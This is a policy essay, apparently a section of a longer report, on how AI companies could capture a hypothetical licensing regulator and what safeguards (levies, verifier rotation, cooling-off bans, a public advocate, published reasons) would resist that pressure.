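### Who writes the standards

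A company can influence a standard by publishing the first draft. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on dangerous capabilities, in 2023. Some of Wei's experts worried that policies like this set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more. The practices may still be good, and Wei and colleagues accept that self-regulation is often beneficial.

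In Europe, companies helped to draft the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. Formal standards bodies have a similar problem, because large companies can pay engineers to attend meetings for years, which small charities can't afford. One of Wei's experts also suspected some companies of deliberately delaying the work.

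### Staff who move between government and industry

Two of Wei's experts independently mentioned Cédric O, who was France's digital minister. After leaving government, he became involved with the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Another expert recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer went to work for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums, though this may have been a coincidence.

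In 100 news articles, Birhane and colleagues found 10 cases of people moving between government and industry: six in the US, three in the UK and one in France. They took 25 articles from a collection researchers had put together on regulation and industry influence, and 75 from Reuters' coverage of AI policy. The cases appeared in 24% of the first group and 5% of the second, so the total depends a lot on which articles they chose.

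The paper labels 249 examples of "capture mechanisms", but these include hyping a technology and complaining about unfair rules. Two people labelled each of the 100 articles. They at first agreed completely on only 21, though they later settled on a final set of labels. The paper says it doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

Staff who move also bring knowledge. A former congressional staffer told Wei that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. Companies have paid for some of these technical positions, which makes it hard to tell whether the offices became better informed or more deferential.

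### A shared outlook

Officials may also come to share AI companies' views without receiving anything from them. In seven of Wei's interviews, experts worried about the influence of status. One thought that politicians echo executives' views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives who dismiss outside critics as out of date and claim that nobody who really understands AI is afraid of it.

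Academics can have similar ties. At a conference on AI ethics, one of Wei's experts asked a small group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever had a connection with DeepMind, and a large share had. A company can fund academics who already agree with it, so it doesn't have to change anyone's mind.

It is very hard to show that a shared outlook amounts to capture, since officials might agree with the industry because the industry is right. None of Wei's experts thought that regulators had started to identify with AI companies the way some financial regulators had with banks.

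### Influence or capture?

Nearly all of this is evidence of influence. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, a critic would also need to identify a harmful decision that the industry's efforts plausibly caused.

Mistral's lobbying comes closest to a clear case of capture, because we know roughly what the company wanted and can compare it with the law. But the final AI Act still covers general-purpose models, though it gives open-weight models lighter duties unless they pose a systemic risk. A critic would have to show that these lighter duties harmed the public and that they resulted from lobbying rather than from some governments' wish to help European companies and researchers.

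Studying one clause at a time would be easier. Dropping the $100 million a year for the FRONTIER Act's new office, for example, weakened supervision. A researcher would still need to find out who asked for this change, what reasons they gave, and what the sponsors' own staff had recommended.

### Protecting the regulator's money

The invented regulator described earlier has a budget of $300 million and oversees five developers. If Congress fixed that budget for several years and funded it with a levy, the regulator would lose no money by refusing a model. The study of fee-funded bank regulators gives this approach some support, since it linked higher fees to more lenient treatment. But a fixed budget can't grow when developers submit twice as many models.

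Fixed funding doesn't protect a regulator from its own leaders either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that it doesn't have to ask Congress every year. In 2025, its acting director declined to request the next payment, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

A cap on any one company's share of the fees would weaken its threat to leave, but the cap can't be very low with only five developers. The lowest possible cap is 20%, which would make all five pay the same flat fee and drive out the smallest. If the two smallest pay only about $3 million between them, the other three have to cover $297 million, so the cap can't be lower than 33%. A reserve of $162 million, enough to replace the largest developer's payments for a year, would probably help more than a cap.

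### Protecting the examination

Assigning verifiers to developers stops developers from shopping for a lenient one, and the Gujarat trial supports assignment as part of a package of measures. Rotation stops verifiers from getting too close to a developer, but each new verifier needs time to learn how the company works. If that takes two months, the regulator loses about 6% of a three-year term or 17% of a one-year term. With only three verifiers on three-year terms, each would return to the same developer after six years away, so it would still have some reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

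Back-checks, which were part of the same package, catch careless or dishonest work. If the verifiers examine 20 models a year at $3 million each, repeating four of those examinations costs $12 million. But a back-check won't expose a problem if both teams use the same weak test. The regulator should therefore spend some of the back-check budget on people who try to break the tests.

### Protecting the people who decide

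The best evidence for restricting regulators' moves to industry comes from patents. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. But *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, found that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, which doesn't fit the idea that banks reward leniency.

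A cooling-off period, during which former officials can't work for companies they regulated, makes a job offer less useful as a bribe. It also puts off good applicants unless the regulator pays well. Raising the pay of 100 technical examiners by $200,000 each, to about $500,000, would cost $20 million a year. If 15 of them left every year and received half their salary during a two-year ban, the regulator would be paying 30 former examiners at any time, which would cost another $7.5 million a year. The ban should also cover the verifiers' staff, who may know more about the developer than the officials do.

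An independent board stops companies from voting for lenient rules. FINRA shows that a board with a public majority can run a large regulator, but not that such a board prevents capture. Board members with no ties to the industry may also know little about AI and rely on staff who have those ties. If the President can dismiss board members at will, a company can influence the board by winning over the President.

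A public advocate is an official whose job is to argue the public's side, and many American states have one for electricity customers. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller, in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014), linked these advocates to lower permitted profits for power companies. That is encouraging, but the risk from an AI model is harder for the public to see than an electricity bill. An AI advocate would need technical staff, security clearances and access to the models. A budget of $6 million would be 2% of the regulator's total.

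### Protecting the decision

Requiring the regulator to publish the reasons for its decisions makes it harder to do a company an unexplained favour. Publishing takes staff time and could reveal something dangerous, so the regulator would have to withhold some details. Most of Wei's experts doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. Agencies write their reasons partly to survive a lawsuit, so the published reasons may not be the real ones. The regulator should therefore also publish what its examiners recommended. On the 737 MAX, for example, that would have made it more obvious when FAA managers overruled their experts.

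Court review protects developers from arbitrary refusals, but it can also make the regulator too willing to approve models. A developer that loses $300 million because of a refusal will sue. If the regulator wrongly approves a model, there may be nobody with legal standing to challenge the decision until the model has hurt someone. Congress could make the pressure on the regulator more even by letting the public advocate appeal an approval to an independent panel inside the agency. Both kinds of appeal would take time, so each would need a deadline.

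A sunset clause ends the licensing law after a set period unless Congress renews it. This removes outdated rules, but it also lets opponents end the law just by blocking its renewal. Even an industry that supports the law gains bargaining power when renewal is due, as drug companies do with the FDA's fee programme. It would be safer to require an independent review every five years and keep the law in force unless Congress repeals it.

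### Can a regulator be too insulated?

A regulator that avoided all contact with AI developers would soon know too little to regulate them. A policy brief from Mila, a Canadian AI institute, identifies a drawback in each of the usual ways to learn from companies. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, may favour participants. Secondments (temporary staff exchanges) build expertise but create a revolving door between regulators and industry. Advisory councils bring in different views, but their value depends on who sits on them.

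Regulators should probably accept some of these risks and limit them. An engineer on secondment from Google, for example, could help design tests for all developers, but shouldn't work on Google's applications or see its competitors' secrets.

A very independent regulator could also make bad decisions that nobody can correct. It might refuse models for years on weak grounds if it has a guaranteed budget, keeps its evidence secret and has a board that the President can't easily remove. Groups other than AI companies would also want to influence it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He is more worried about groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and the media. A ban on industry money and board members would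 have to cover these groups too, or the regulator might refuse a model because it is too good at legal work.

### One licensing body under pressure

Suppose Congress gives the $300 million regulator all these safeguards, with the five-year review instead of a sunset clause. Retests, higher pay, the cooling-off period and the public advocate cost $45.5 million a year, about 15% of the budget. The largest developer then learns that its verifier has found a serious problem in a model the developer wants to release next month.

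| What the developer tries | What stands in its way | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening to stop paying | A levy set by law, and a reserve | Asking Congress to cut the levy |
| Switching to a lenient verifier | Assignment for a fixed term | Waiting for the next rotation |
| Offering the examiner a job | Good pay, a two-year ban and retests | Offering a job that starts after the ban |
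| Hiding test logs, or discouraging staff from talking | Licence conditions on access and dismissals | Never running the test that would have created the log |
| Persuading the board that the test is flawed | Published recommendations and the public advocate | The argument itself, if only the developer understands the test |
| Suing | A deadline, and reasons that can stand up in court | Wearing down a regulator with fewer lawyers |
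| Lobbying for a new law or a friendlier board | Disclosure of lobbying and donations | Almost everything |

The safeguards work best against pressure on a particular examination. They do much less to protect test design, because most of the people who can design the tests work for the developers or used to. Public money for university laboratories with their own computing power would help, but it would take years to train enough people. A shared outlook is also hard to regulate. Many of Wei's experts thought targeted measures against it wouldn't work, though hiring people from different backgrounds might help a little.

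The largest gap in the safeguards is political, because no agency can stop Congress from rewriting its law or the President from choosing its leaders, nor should it be able to in a democracy. Campaign finance rules might reduce the companies' advantage, but they fall outside a licensing bill and would face constitutional limits.

The regulator could at least make capture easier to detect. Suppose its board overruled the examiners 20 times in five years, 18 of them in a developer's favour. The examiners might have been too cautious. But if the models the board approved over their objections later caused more incidents than other models, the public would have evidence that the decisions had done harm. A public log of the board's meetings with developers would then help show whether they had influenced those decisions.
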